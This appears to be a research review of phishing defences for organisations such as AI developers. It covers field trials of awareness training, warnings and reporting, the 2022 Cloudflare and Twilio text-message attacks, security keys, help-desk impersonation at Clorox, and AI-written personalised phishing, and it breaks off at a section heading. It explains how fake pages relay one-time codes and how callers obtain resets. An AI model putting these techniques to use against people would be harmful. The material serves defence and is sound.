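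Hydari and colleagues tried to separate these effects at their university, where clicking also triggered a lesson. Employees who engaged with the lesson page were more likely to click again than those who dismissed it, and the researchers suspect that a mistake without consequences may embolden people. The design of the page also seemed to matter. Pages that urged people to report suspicious emails, or that explained the emotions and mental shortcuts a lure exploits, largely removed the tendency to click again. Pages that marked up the warning signs in the email slightly increased it. This finding counts against the San Diego contextual lessons, which relied on such warning signs.

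Even if the lessons caused the whole 19% difference and every employee finished one, good lures would still work. The vacation policy email would have fooled about 27% of the control group instead of 31%.

### More than half the staff in eight months

By the end of the trial, 11,077 of the 19,789 employees had clicked a phishing link at least once. One simple explanation is that a careless minority kept clicking while everyone else was safe. Another is that everyone had a similar chance of clicking each month.

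Multiplying together the shares of people who did not click on each of the hospital's eight most widely sent lures gives 0.34. If clicks were independent, as the second explanation implies, 34% of employees would click on none of the eight and 66% would click on at least one. The same assumption gives the expected number of repeat clickers.

| Clicked on at least | Share of employees | Expected if independent |
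|---|---|---|
| 1 email | 56% | 66% |
| 2 emails | 25.9% | 25% |
| 3 emails | 9.8% | 5.5% |
| 4 emails | 3.5% | 0.8% |

More employees than expected never clicked, and more than expected clicked three or four times, so clicks did cluster in some employees. Part of the shortfall in the first row arose because employees received only about 7.5 emails on average, as some joined or left during the trial and the researchers discarded some faulty data. Receiving fewer emails can't explain why the share of employees who clicked four times was over four times the expected share.

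Most of the clicks came from employees who clicked only once or twice, not from a small careless group. About 30% of employees clicked exactly once and 16% exactly twice, and together they produced roughly two-thirds of all clicks. The 3.5% who clicked at least four times, about 700 people, produced about 15%.

Hundreds of employees avoided the first seven emails and clicked on the eighth, so a clean record did not prove that someone was safe. An AI developer could lower its risk somewhat by giving access to its model weights only to people who had passed several tests, but many of those people would still click on a convincing enough phishing email.

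### How far the results reach

The trial covered one hospital system, whose doctors, nurses and administrators differ from the staff of an AI developer. Ho and colleagues cite similar results from randomised trials elsewhere, including one at a Swiss company, so the finding that training does little is less specific to hospitals than the click rates are. The analysis code is public, but peer reviewers noted that the hospital's policies prevent the researchers from releasing the raw data, so outsiders can't check the statistics.

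The trial counted only clicks, not what employees did afterward. At Hydari's university, people entered passwords much less often than they clicked. If the lessons taught employees to stop at the login page after clicking a link, the trial would have recorded no improvement. It also didn't measure how quickly employees reported the emails.

Other features of the trial could push the estimates in either direction. The test emails skipped the mail filter, so real attackers would reach fewer people. But all ten lures were stock templates and lacked the research on each recipient that goes into personalised AI-written email. The error page may have made some of the control group suspicious, which would make the lessons look less useful than they were. The hospital had also assured employees that their results wouldn't affect their jobs, so they had little reason to study the lesson.

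### The training industry's replies

Training vendors mostly responded that the hospital had tested the wrong kind of training. Proofpoint, whose emails and lessons the hospital used, calls the results predictable in *Training Efficacy*, because people learn little from annual videos and forget what they do learn. It recommends interactive lessons within 24 hours of a failed test, once the embarrassment has worn off. However, Proofpoint attributes the 1.7-point improvement to the annual course, when it came from the embedded lessons, and credits the 19% to the contextual interactive lesson alone, though that figure covers both interactive versions.

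In SC Media's *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, Roger Grimes, a representative of KnowBe4, which supplied the hospital's annual course, dismissed such findings as coming from "limited, sub-optimal studies" that never run training the way his company recommends. He said that its customers' click rates fall from more than 30% to under 5% with training and simulations at least once a month. The San Diego simulations were also monthly, so their frequency can't explain the difference. Grimes, who acknowledges his bias, has data from 70,000 customers, but click rates may also have fallen because the lures became easier or employees learned to recognise the tests. The San Diego trial avoided this weakness of before-and-after comparisons by comparing employees in different tracks.

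Hoxhunt's *The Wall Street Journal got it wrong* makes a better case for a different design, with frequent 30-second interactive exercises for everyone and rewards for reporting. After the energy company AES switched to this kind of training, the share of employees who failed simulations fell from 7.6% to 1.6%, and the share who reported them rose from 11.5% to 60.5%. Hoxhunt, which sells the training, concedes that none of its cases is a randomised trial. Its proposal would still address the two problems in the San Diego data, because the exercises would reach employees who don't click and would take very little time.

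University of South Florida's *Falling for “fake” phishing* (2025) offers some independent support for teaching everyone. It describes three experiments in which researchers sent simulated phishing emails to thousands of students. Some students got immediate feedback if they clicked, while others got a message days later explaining the test, whether or not they had clicked. The delayed message worked better, and its benefit lasted for months. Students aren't employees, and KnowBe4 donated software licences and research funding, but the researchers compared the two methods directly.

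The other obvious remedy is to make people finish their training. Tóth and colleagues studied a programme in which employees who failed a simulation had to complete a short course before returning to normal work, and the rate of unsafe responses halved within six months. The study had no untrained control group, so easier lures or growing familiarity with the tests could account for some of the drop. A research review by the news site Cybersecurity Dive describes a less encouraging result from a US healthcare organisation, where researchers sent 20 test campaigns to more than 5,400 employees and required training for anyone who had clicked on at least five of the first 15. Those people remained more likely to click than their colleagues.

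Others in the industry argue that clicks are the wrong thing to measure. McKerchar explains in *Phake phishing* that the security firm Sophos judges its own simulations by how many employees report the email and how fast, because one early report lets the security team block the attack for everyone else. Training seems to influence reporting more than clicking. According to Verizon's 2025 report, as quoted by the security company DomainTools, about 21% of recently trained users reported simulated phishing, against a base rate of 5%, while recent training changed the click rate by only 5% in relative terms. Companies that train often may also encourage reporting in other ways, so training may not account for the whole difference in reporting.

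The San Diego researchers would rather spend the money on technology. Their two main recommendations, according to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, are two-factor authentication and password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine site. Both would make a click less likely to lead to a compromised account, without reducing the number of clicks.

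## The Swiss company study and what training can change

An earlier study at a Swiss company recorded what employees did after clicking and how quickly anyone reported the email, which the San Diego trial did not. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees for 15 months and tested a training page, warnings on suspicious emails and a button for reporting them. Employees who got the training page fell for more emails than those who didn't. Warnings cut these failures by about two-thirds. In the last five months, staff reports pointed to more than 250 real phishing campaigns.

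### Eight emails in 15 months

The company had over 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT services, and it chose the participants at random. From July 2019 to October 2020 it sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails at random times. Five linked to a fake website and three had an attachment. The researchers counted clicks and, separately, dangerous actions, which were submitting login details or enabling macros (small programs inside a document that can install malware).

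Participants clicked on 5.67% of the emails and took the dangerous action on 4.14%. Over the whole study, 32.10% clicked at least once and 25.43% took at least one dangerous action. Nearly three-quarters of clicks led to a dangerous action, while at Hydari's university people entered passwords about a quarter as often as they clicked. The Swiss ratio is probably too high, because the company couldn't tell when someone opened an attachment, so for those three emails the researchers recorded a click only if the person also enabled macros. Nobody checked whether the passwords people entered were real, either.

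The averages also understate how susceptible the staff were, because two-thirds of the participants saw a warning on every test email. The others clicked on about 10% of the emails, not far below the 13.8% in San Diego's control group.

Shop staff who spent the day in one specialised program failed more often than both office workers and people who rarely used a computer. Employees aged 18 and 19 clicked the most. Men and women differed only because they did different jobs. Lain and colleagues doubt that their results apply to companies with very specialised IT workers, such as software firms, and an AI developer is more like those companies than like a logistics company.

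### Warnings on suspicious emails

The company randomly gave each participant a short warning, a detailed one or none. The short warning was a generic line above the email saying that it looked suspicious. The detailed warning added reasons, such as a link that led somewhere other than the address it displayed. The rates below are the study's counts divided by the roughly 39,300 emails each group received.

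| Warning | Clicked | Dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| Short | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| Detailed | 3.3% | 2.3% |

No lesson in any of the randomised trials had an effect nearly this large. The extra detail made no significant difference, so the benefit probably came from making people pause rather than teaching them what to look for.

The warnings would probably help less in everyday use. The company put them on its test emails but not on the real emails that its filter classed as suspicious but let through, so participants could learn that a warning meant a test. People might also stop noticing the warnings if they appeared above many harmless messages. The filter also has to detect something wrong before it can add a warning, and a well-researched email to one engineer may contain little for it to detect.

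Even if warnings work as well as they did in the study, they don't stop an attacker who can write to many people. If fifty employees respond independently, the chance that at least one takes the dangerous action falls from 98% without a warning to 69% with the detailed warning.

### More failures after the training page

Half of the participants saw a training page whenever they took a dangerous action. It told them that they had failed a test, pointed out the clues they had missed and offered a video and quizzes, which were voluntary. The other half did not see the page.

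The group with the training page took 2,730 dangerous actions and the group without it took 2,155, a difference of 27%. The failure rate was about 4.6% of emails with the page and 3.7% without it, a small difference but very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). It came from people who failed repeatedly. In the training group, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other group. This fits the page being the cause, because nobody saw it before their first failure.

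The training page may plausibly have made people more susceptible to phishing by making them feel protected, but the evidence is thin. The researchers sent a questionnaire to 1,000 participants, and only 151 completed it. Of the respondents who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe and 40% chose the statement that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had blocked a real attack. However, respondents may have trusted the company's defences just as much before they saw the page.

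Lain and colleagues limit their conclusion to this way of delivering voluntary training. The training pages in the San Diego study were also voluntary and reduced the click rate by 1.7 percentage points, so such pages don't always do harm.

### The reminder without the lesson

An employee who fails a phishing test gets a lesson, is reminded that phishing exists and may worry about their boss finding out. Lain, Jost and colleagues tried to separate these effects in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study at a Swiss company with about 60,000 employees. From August to October 2021, 4,554 of them received three simulated phishing emails, at least two weeks apart. They failed only if they entered login details on the fake site.

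Some employees who failed saw a training page immediately, and others got a link to it the next morning. Another group got no training page, only an email, copied to their manager, saying that a second failure would mean mandatory training. Employees in the control group never learned that they had failed. The table covers only people who failed at least once.

| After a failure | People | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
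|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page at once | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Training page next day | 146 | 13.7% | 0% |
| Threat of mandatory training | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Page at once and threat | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The immediate training page reduced repeat failures compared with doing nothing, but most of that result comes from the last column, where 7.9% is ten people and 0.7% is one. The page had no significant effect on how often people clicked. The threat reduced both clicks and failures, and it reduced clicks significantly more than the page did. Adding the page to the threat had no measurable further benefit.

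The researchers conclude that the effect comes from the reminder and that the content adds nothing. The data fit that explanation, but no group in the study received a plain reminder, without a lesson or a threat. Fear of embarrassment might explain the effect of an email copied to a manager equally well.

Interviews with 25 participants, 20 of whom had failed at least two tests, support the view that the lesson's content mattered little. Almost everyone who had seen the training page said they hadn't gone through it. The few who had read it already knew the advice and had still fallen for all three emails. One described working through a full inbox as "You just click: Next, next, next". Some had mistaken the page for a security feature, as the earlier questionnaire suggested. Others had concluded that nearly all the phishing they got at work was a test and that failing had no serious consequences.

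Mandatory training for people who had failed twice made no significant difference. This is weak evidence that the training doesn't work, because those people had at most one more email on which to improve.

### Training everyone first

San Diego's embedded lessons reached only people who clicked, and most of them closed the page within seconds. A trial at a US financial technology firm avoided both problems by requiring employees to complete their training before the test. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) analysed results for 12,511 employees. The firm had randomly assigned them to video lectures with a quiz, the same lectures plus interactive exercises, or no training until after the study. Within three months of the training, each person received one of 19 simulated phishing emails.

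| Group | People | Clicked | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 462 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Lectures | 6,023 | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Lectures and exercises | 6,026 | 10.4% | 9.9% |

Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.450 for clicks and p = 0.417 for reports). The trial had less statistical power than its 12,511 participants suggest, because the firm had to train most of its staff for legal reasons and the untrained group was small. A rough 95% interval for the effect of training on clicks runs from a decrease of 2 percentage points to an increase of 3.5. A large benefit is unlikely, but the trial could have missed one the size of San Diego's.

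The firm's security staff had rated the difficulty of each email on a NIST scale, which is based on the number of visible clues in the message and how well its story fits the recipient's work. Click rates rose from 7.0% for easy emails to 8.7% for medium and 15.0% for hard ones. Replacing hard tests with easy ones would therefore alone cut a company's click rate by 53%. KnowBe4 credits a year of training with an 86% fall, according to *Research Finds Training Can Produce Huge Reductions in Phishing Success* (2025).

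The trial's one hopeful result is that training seemed to help more with hard emails than with easy ones, by 9 to 10 percentage points. Part of that difference appears to come from trained employees clicking more on easy emails, rather than less on hard ones. If training affected medium emails about as much as easy ones, the overall rates imply that it raised clicks on easy emails by about 4 points and lowered clicks on hard emails by about 5.

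A 5-point drop on the hardest emails would be useful. Rozema and Davis treat the overall pattern as not statistically significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Caution still seems right, because only about 170 untrained people would have received a hard email, and the San Diego training did almost nothing against the most effective lure used there.

### Staff as detectors

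At the Swiss company, employees could report a suspicious message with one click on a button in their email program. An automatic system then examined the message more thoroughly than the normal filter had time to, and IT staff could confirm or reverse its verdict. Once a company knows an email is malicious, it can block the link and remove other copies from inboxes.

Of the 14,733 participants, 4,260 reported at least one email, and about 9% of the simulated phishing emails were reported. Office workers who used computers all day reported 22%, which is probably a better guide to the reporting rate at an AI developer. Reporting didn't decline over the 15 months.

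About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30–40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 employees received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would very probably arrive within five minutes. If each report has a 10% chance of arriving within five minutes, the chance of at least one is 93% with 25 reports but only 57% with eight, so their figures support the five-minute claim only at the upper end of the range. At least one report within half an hour is very likely in either case.

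The study's 68% figure for the accuracy of reports appears to include the simulated emails. Employees also reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the simulation, of which 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, so at most 18% of these reports concerned an actual attack. The false alarms created little work for the company because the automatic system dealt with most of them and IT staff had to handle only about 1.5 emails a day. In the last five months of the study, employees reported 918 real phishing emails. The researchers searched for similar messages and linked these emails to 252 campaigns totalling 28,830 emails.

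Rozema and Davis also compared the time of the first report with the time of the first click for 17 of their test emails. The report came first for nine, typically by about half an hour. A result near 50% is unsurprising when employees report and click about equally often. Training didn't reliably make reports come before clicks. The report came first for 75% of the emails in the lecture group but only 29% in the group that also did exercises, and with so few emails the difference could be due to chance.

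So in about half of these tests, somebody clicked before anybody reported the email. Reporting still limits the damage after a click, particularly if the report comes from the person who fell for the email. At the Swiss company, 6% of those who took a dangerous action without being shown the training page reported the email immediately afterward.

Reporting gives much less protection against a small, targeted attack. If an attacker writes to five engineers who each have a 22% chance of reporting the email, the chance that at least one ever reports it is 71%, assuming they act independently. The chance of a report within half an hour is only about a third. If the attacker writes to one engineer, no colleague can warn the company about the same email.

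### Does training make people report more?

DomainTools quotes Verizon figures in which staff reported 21% of simulated phishing after recent training, against a base rate of 5%. If training caused that difference, the effect would be one of the best reasons to train staff.

The financial technology trial suggests that most of the difference has a cause other than training. Both of its courses taught employees to use the report button, yet the reporting rate was only 0.8 points higher among trained employees than untrained ones. The approximate 95% interval runs from 2 points lower to 3.5 points higher, which rules out an effect of 16 points at that firm. The users in Verizon's data were not randomly assigned to recent training, and some of those with recent training may be new employees who are keen to follow the rules.

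The trial can't rule out a large effect from training where employees have never learned how to report. Its untrained group worked for a regulated company with mandatory security courses, so most of them had presumably come across the reporting button before. Telling people about the button for the first time could easily help more than reminding them of it.

Rewards don't seem to increase reporting. In the Swiss follow-up, the company promised some employees a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email, and they reported no more than anyone else. Several of the employees interviewed considered reporting part of their job.

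Feedback on reported emails looks more promising. In the first Swiss study, employees who were told that an email they had reported was malicious went on to report more. However, only people who had reported a malicious or simulated email could get that message. The comparison group included employees who had reported only harmless emails, and they may have been less active reporters anyway.

### Why laboratory results look better

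Many earlier studies found that training works, and they may have been right about what they measured. Rozema and Davis list two recent laboratory studies with 96 and 117 university students, alongside field studies with thousands of employees. In laboratory experiments, which give researchers more control, active exercises and immediate feedback have improved people's ability to spot phishing in the short term.

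But volunteers who have to sort genuine emails from fake ones are already looking for fakes, so their scores are limited by what they know, which a lesson can improve. The employees interviewed in Switzerland mostly knew how to recognize phishing but weren't thinking about it when the email arrived. A lesson could therefore improve the volunteers' results a great deal and hardly affect the employees'. Volunteers also tend to take the test soon after the lesson.

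Similarly, a 2024 meta-analysis of 69 studies, by Leiden University researchers, found that training significantly improves knowledge and attitudes, but that "changes in behaviour can only be observed minimally", according to the passage quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

If attention is the problem, a prompt just before the attack should work better than a course months earlier. In *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* (2026), Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues tested this at a large Norwegian hospital. They randomly assigned about 830 staff to one of two versions of a survey, one of which contained a short message meant to make people uncomfortable about clicking despite knowing the risks of phishing. Staff then received a simulated phishing email that exploited a current geopolitical crisis.

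Of the people who had read the message, 14 of 32 clicked (44%), compared with 22 of 34 who had answered the survey without it (65%). The 95% interval for this 21-point difference runs from 45 points fewer clicks to 3 points more. The main statistical test, which also included staff who hadn't answered the survey, found no significant difference (P = 0.22). The message may have helped a lot or not at all, and with a single test email the study can't show how long any benefit would last. The study provides a much firmer base rate, because one topical email fooled 396 of the 753 hospital staff who hadn't answered the survey (53%).

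### How long the benefit lasts

If training works mainly as a reminder, its effect should depend on how soon the next phishing email arrives. The four large trials differ in how long that gap was.

| Trial | Time until the next test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss follow-up | From about two weeks | Fewer repeat failures |
| San Diego | About a month | Slightly fewer clicks |
| First Swiss study | About two months on average | More failures |
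| Financial technology firm | Up to three months | No detectable effect |

Lain and colleagues suggest this explanation, noting that the studies which found no improvement had spaced their emails further apart. It also fits the Twente experiment, where a warning seemed to wear off within two weeks. The pattern is only suggestive, because the trials also differed in their lessons, lures and definitions of failure. Fading can explain why a lesson stops helping, but not why the first Swiss study found harm. In the University of South Florida's experiments, a message explaining the test to every student helped for months, so the effects of some kinds of training may last longer than the Swiss results suggest.

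Reminders may also explain part of the improvement that Tóth and colleagues found with mandatory courses, because the employees in their study received test emails throughout the year.

The best-supported option for a company is to tell people promptly and briefly that they have failed a test. In the Swiss follow-up, a notice the next day reduced the share of people who failed a second test from about 24% to 14%, whether it linked to a lesson or threatened one. The study lasted only six weeks, so nobody knows whether the effect would last through a year of such notices. An annual course may still be necessary to meet legal requirements or to show new staff where the report button is, but neither the San Diego study nor the one at the financial technology firm found that such a course made employees click less.

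## Text messages to Cloudflare and Twilio staff in 2022

In the summer of 2022, attackers sent text messages to employees of the technology companies Cloudflare and Twilio, and some employees at each company typed their passwords into a fake login page. The attackers used the passwords to reach customer data at Twilio, but got no further at Cloudflare because logging in there also required a hardware key. Training is meant to reduce the number of people who fall for a phish, but the key protected Cloudflare even after employees had fallen for one.

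### Three passwords at Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs network and security services for websites, so its staff probably resemble an AI developer's more than hospital or shop workers do. Cloudflare (2022) reported that at least 76 employees received the text messages on their work and personal phones within a minute on 20 July. The link in the messages led to a copy of the company's login page, which uses software from the login provider Okta. The attackers had registered the web address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's search for lookalike addresses to find it. Text messages also bypass the company's email filter.

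Three of 76 employees entered their passwords, or 3.9%, with an approximate 95% interval of 1% to 11%. This is an ordinary rate, between the 3% at Hydari's university and the 7.6% for Swiss employees who saw no warning.

Both counts may be too low. Cloudflare reported more than 100 messages in its timeline, some to employees' relatives, so somewhat more than 76 employees may have received one. The company identified victims partly by searching its login records for attempts with a correct password but no security key. That search would miss anyone whose password the attackers never tried.

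Quick reporting may also have kept the number down. The first reports arrived within about a minute of the first message. Two minutes later the security team had confirmed that company devices were blocking the fake site, and after another six minutes it had warned all staff. Cloudflare encourages employees to report anything suspicious, accepts that over 90% of reports are false alarms, and didn't reprimand the three who had entered their passwords. But at a rate of 3.9%, an attack on 76 people would still have about a 95% chance of getting at least one password.

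### Customer data at Twilio

Companies use Twilio to send text messages and verify phone numbers. According to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022), attackers posing as its IT department sent hundreds of texts to current and former employees in mid-July. Some employees entered their credentials on fake Okta pages, and the attackers used these credentials to get into internal administrative tools. Twilio discovered the intrusion on 4 August and last saw unauthorised activity on 9 August. It believes the same attackers had already gained access on 29 June by tricking an employee over the phone, and that they kept this earlier access for up to 12 hours.

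| | Cloudflare | Twilio |
|---|---|---|
| Text messages | Over 100, to at least 76 employees and some relatives | Hundreds, to current and former employees |
| Entered a password | 3 | "Some" |
| Second login step | Hardware key | Not stated; hardware keys for all staff came afterwards |
| Outcome | No systems compromised | 209 customers and 93 users of its Authy app affected |

Twilio had over 270,000 customers and about 75 million users of Authy, its app for generating login codes. The attackers reached only a tiny share of them, but they could choose whom to target. They added their own devices to 93 Authy accounts. Group-IB, a security firm that investigated the wider campaign, says the breach also let them try to move accounts on the messaging app Signal to new phones. Signal had reported that about 1,900 accounts were probably affected.

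The Twilio breach also affected companies whose staff had not been deceived. Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine* explains that Twilio was one of two services Okta used to text login codes, and that the intruders had accessed data relevant to Okta. A company that relies on texted codes therefore depends partly on how well its supplier's employees resist deception.

### What the comparison can't prove

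The same campaign targeted Cloudflare and Twilio within weeks, and only Cloudflare is known to have required hardware keys. Comparing the two incidents can't isolate the effect of the keys, because a company that adopts them early probably also has better monitoring and faster reporting. Cloudflare, for example, blocked the fake site within minutes.

The attackers may also have put more effort into Twilio. Okta often saw this group target the same organisation with several fake sites within hours. Twilio said the attackers kept switching phone carriers and hosting providers to resume their attacks. Cloudflare had seen no second wave when it published its report, less than three weeks after the first.

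Twilio's staff may have been no easier to fool than Cloudflare's. At Cloudflare's rate, 200 messages to current employees would have produced about eight passwords, which is consistent with Twilio's statement that "some" employees were fooled. Twilio had sent security advisories about these tactics in the weeks before it disclosed the breach, but it doesn't say whether the people who entered their passwords had seen an advisory.

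Cloudflare's login records are better evidence than the comparison with Twilio. They include attempts in which the attackers had the correct password and failed only because they lacked the security key. But three cases are too few to establish how often stolen passwords lead to access when a key is required. Even if half of them did, three in a row would fail one time in eight. The case for a rate near zero depends mostly on how the keys work.

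### Why a fake site can relay a code but not a key

Many companies require a one-time code as well as a password. The code arrives by text or appears in an app, and it soon expires. This protects against someone who bought an old password, but not against someone who is communicating with the employee at that moment. When the employee enters a password on the fake page, the attacker immediately enters it on the genuine one. The genuine site then requests a code. The fake page requests the same code from the employee, and the attacker passes it on before it expires. Both the password and the code are correct, so the genuine site cannot detect that the employee typed them somewhere else.

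Group-IB found that the campaign had collected 9,931 sets of credentials and 5,441 codes since March 2022, from people at organisations that together used at least 136 email domains. If each code belonged to a different set of credentials, more than half of the people who gave away a password also gave away a code. The real share could differ because some people may have tried several times and some companies may not have used codes. The attackers used simple tools, and the technique was still in use in early 2026, when ThaiCERT's *Hackers Use Vishing to Impersonate IT Staff* (2026) described callers who sent employees to fake sites to capture passwords and codes, then registered their own devices for future logins.

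A hardware key replaces the code with a calculation that depends on the web address:

1. When an employee registers the key with a website, the key creates two linked numbers. The private number stays on the key, and the website stores the public one.
2. At each login, the website sends a challenge, which is a new random number.
3. The browser passes the challenge to the key, along with the address of the site that is actually open.
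4. The key uses the private number for that address to sign the challenge. Signing is a calculation that only the holder of the private number can carry out.
5. The website uses the public number to check the signature.

An attacker can fetch a real challenge from the genuine site and forward it through the fake page. But the browser gives the key the fake site's address, so the key can't produce a signature that the genuine site will accept. A convincing page doesn't help the attacker, because the employee has no code to type or read aloud. The attacker can't reuse an old signature either, because every login has a new challenge. Passkeys work the same way but can be stored on a phone or laptop, where the owner unlocks them with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.

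NIST's 2025 digital identity guidelines define phishing resistance as protection "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person logging in. Under these rules, a code that people type in by hand never qualifies. NIST notes that an attacker could defeat methods that rely on the site's name by fraudulently obtaining a certificate for the genuine address. That is far harder than fooling an employee, and some smart cards block this attack by also tying the login to the particular connection.

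Keys give this protection only if the company stops accepting weaker methods, since an attacker can otherwise ask for a code. The change took Cloudflare more than two years. It handed out keys in late 2018, but some of its applications didn't support them, and it first required them in July 2020, for a single service. In February 2021, after employees reported calls from someone who claimed to work in the IT department, it required keys for every login. If the 2022 texts had arrived two years earlier, the attacker might have got into some systems with the three passwords and a relayed code.

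### Google's experience with security keys

Google, which had a much larger workforce, began requiring staff to use security keys instead of one-time codes in early 2017. In July 2018, when it had more than 85,000 employees, the company told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that it had seen "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since the change.

Google didn't say how many people had given away a password, and the site's author, Brian Krebs, pointed out that some might still do so. If each employee had received one convincing phishing message in those 18 months and 3% had entered a password, as at Hydari's university, attackers would have had about 2,500 passwords. Without the keys, a company with that many stolen passwords would very probably have had some takeovers. Still, the statement comes from Google itself, can't include takeovers that nobody noticed, and gives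 no figure for the years before 2017. It supports the view that almost no passwords stolen by phishing led to takeovers, but it doesn't show that employees became harder to deceive.

A hardware key can't prevent an attack in which an employee logs in to the genuine site and approves an unauthorised app there. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes callers who posed as IT support and persuaded employees to connect such an app to their company's Salesforce system, a database of customers and sales contacts. The app could then copy the data.

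In June 2025, similar activity affected one of Google's Salesforce systems, which stored contact details and notes on small and medium businesses. The intruders copied some of the data before Google cut off their access. Google described the data as basic and largely public. It didn't explain how the intruders got in, so the incident doesn't prove that anyone got past a security key. The most direct defence against such calls is to let only a few administrators approve new apps, a measure Google recommends.

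Attackers can also get around a login by installing software that gives them control of a computer. In the 2022 campaign, the fake page tried to download a remote-access program after someone entered a password and code. None of Cloudflare's employees got to that step, and the company says its security software would have blocked the installation. Group-IB thinks the attackers set the page up badly, since they sent the link to phones rather than computers.

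### Calls to the help desk

Employees lose security keys and break phones, so a company needs some way to restore their access. An attacker can pose as one of these employees and ask the help desk for a reset, whereas the callers in the IRS tests posed as the help desk. If the help desk resets the password and registers a new device, the strength of the employee's original login method no longer matters.

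The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *‘Vishing’ Is a Growing Social Engineering Threat* describes a criminal group, active since at least early 2022, that called help desks in this way. The best-documented case is an August 2023 attack on Clorox, a US maker of cleaning products, because the company later sued its help desk contractor and included call transcripts in the complaint.

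The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* gives Clorox's version of events. On 11 August a caller posing as an employee asked for a password reset. An agent at the contractor, Cognizant, reset two passwords and then the employee's second login step without checking who was calling. The caller phoned again that day for further resets and had the phone number for the employee's login codes changed. After looking around the network, the attacker used the same trick to take over an IT security worker's account, which had much wider access.

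Clorox alleges in a lawsuit that it discovered the intrusion after three hours but still had to take its systems offline and process orders by hand. It estimates the damage at $380 million. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had reasonably performed, and blamed Clorox's own security (Insurance Journal, 2025). In the statements quoted, Cognizant doesn't deny that the agents made the resets.

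The complaint describes at least five calls, all of them successful. That can't serve as a base rate for help desks, because a company whose help desk refuses such callers has no reason to sue. But even a fairly careful help desk could be a serious weakness if attackers can keep calling. If each call had a 10% chance of success and the calls were independent, five calls would give an attacker a 41% chance of at least one reset, even if every password stolen by phishing were useless.

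### Which identity check would have worked

Clorox's rules required agents to use an identity-checking tool or, if it was unavailable, to ask for the account's username and the name of the employee's manager. The agents allegedly did neither. The tool might have stopped the caller, but the two questions might not have. *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026), by the security firm Mandiant, advises help desks to refuse requests when the caller's only proof of identity is an employee number, a social security number or a manager's name. The attackers Mandiant was tracking already had such details from earlier breaches.

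Calling the employee back on a known number would probably have stopped the Clorox attack at the first request, because the real employee would have said they hadn't asked for a reset. The number has to come from a record the caller can't change. Once the Clorox agent had changed the number on the account, a call to the new number would have reached the attacker. Criminals can also persuade a phone company to transfer someone's number to them, so a callback isn't enough to protect the most sensitive accounts.

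Mandiant also recommends getting approval from the employee's manager through a separate channel. This only helps if the manager contacts the employee first instead of simply approving the request as some IRS managers did in 2004.

Mandiant says that during periods of heightened risk, help desks should require a live video call in which the employee holds a government ID next to their face, or an in-person visit if a call isn't possible. These checks are slow and inconvenient, but a company could reserve them for the few accounts that would let an attacker do the most damage. A help desk agent shouldn't rely on recognising a colleague's voice, and NIST doesn't allow automated voice comparison as a login method either.

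Clorox's rules also required an email to the employee and their manager after each reset, which the agents allegedly never sent. These emails could have exposed the attack before the caller moved on to the second account, though they wouldn't have prevented the first reset. NIST likewise requires a notification after every account recovery.

If an account uses two login steps, NIST allows its owner to recover it with two separate recovery codes, with one code and a login method they still have, or by repeating the original identity check. With codes, the help desk doesn't have to judge whether a caller sounds honest. But an attacker can trick an employee into giving away a recovery code just as easily as a login code. A spare hardware key avoids that problem. Cloudflare gives every employee two keys, so someone who loses one can log in with the other without calling anyone.

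## Two experiments with AI-written personalised email

The test emails in the training trials were mostly stock templates. An email about the recipient's own work is more convincing, but a person needs between several minutes and half an hour to research and write one. AI models can do both for a few cents. Heiding and colleagues sent such emails to volunteers in 2024, and 54% of them clicked. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent them to the staff of a German university, and about 10% clicked, compared with 4% for generic phishing. The university study is the better guide to how employees behave. But the estimate that personalisation almost triples the click rate comes from comparing different kinds of people, and among similar people the rate less than doubles.

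### Human writers' early lead

In 2023, phishing emails written by people still drew more clicks than those written by AI. In an IBM test that year, 14% of recipients clicked on a human-written email and 11% on one written with ChatGPT, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows*. Heiding and others found a larger gap among 112 participants in *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024). According to Czybik and colleagues, GPT-4's emails had click rates of up to 44%, and emails that people wrote using psychological techniques had rates of up to 79%.

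The training firm Hoxhunt has repeated the comparison since 2023. Its AI-written emails were 31% less effective than its human experts' in 2023, 10% less effective in 2024 and 24% more effective by March 2025. SecurityWeek calls this a 55% improvement, which adds the 31% and 24% gaps. The AI emails went from 0.69 times as effective as the human ones to 1.24 times, an increase of 80%. Neither figure shows how many people clicked. Hoxhunt also switched from prompting a chatbot to using a purpose-built AI agent, so the trend reflects changes in its own tool as well as progress in AI models. Hoxhunt has a commercial interest in the result because it sells training against such emails, but the direction of the trend is plausible and fits the academic results.

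AI had matched human writers at generic phishing by about the same time. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a test on about 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside the university worked as well as emails by communications professionals. So it matters more whether AI can also do the research that makes an email personal.

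### 101 volunteers who expected marketing emails

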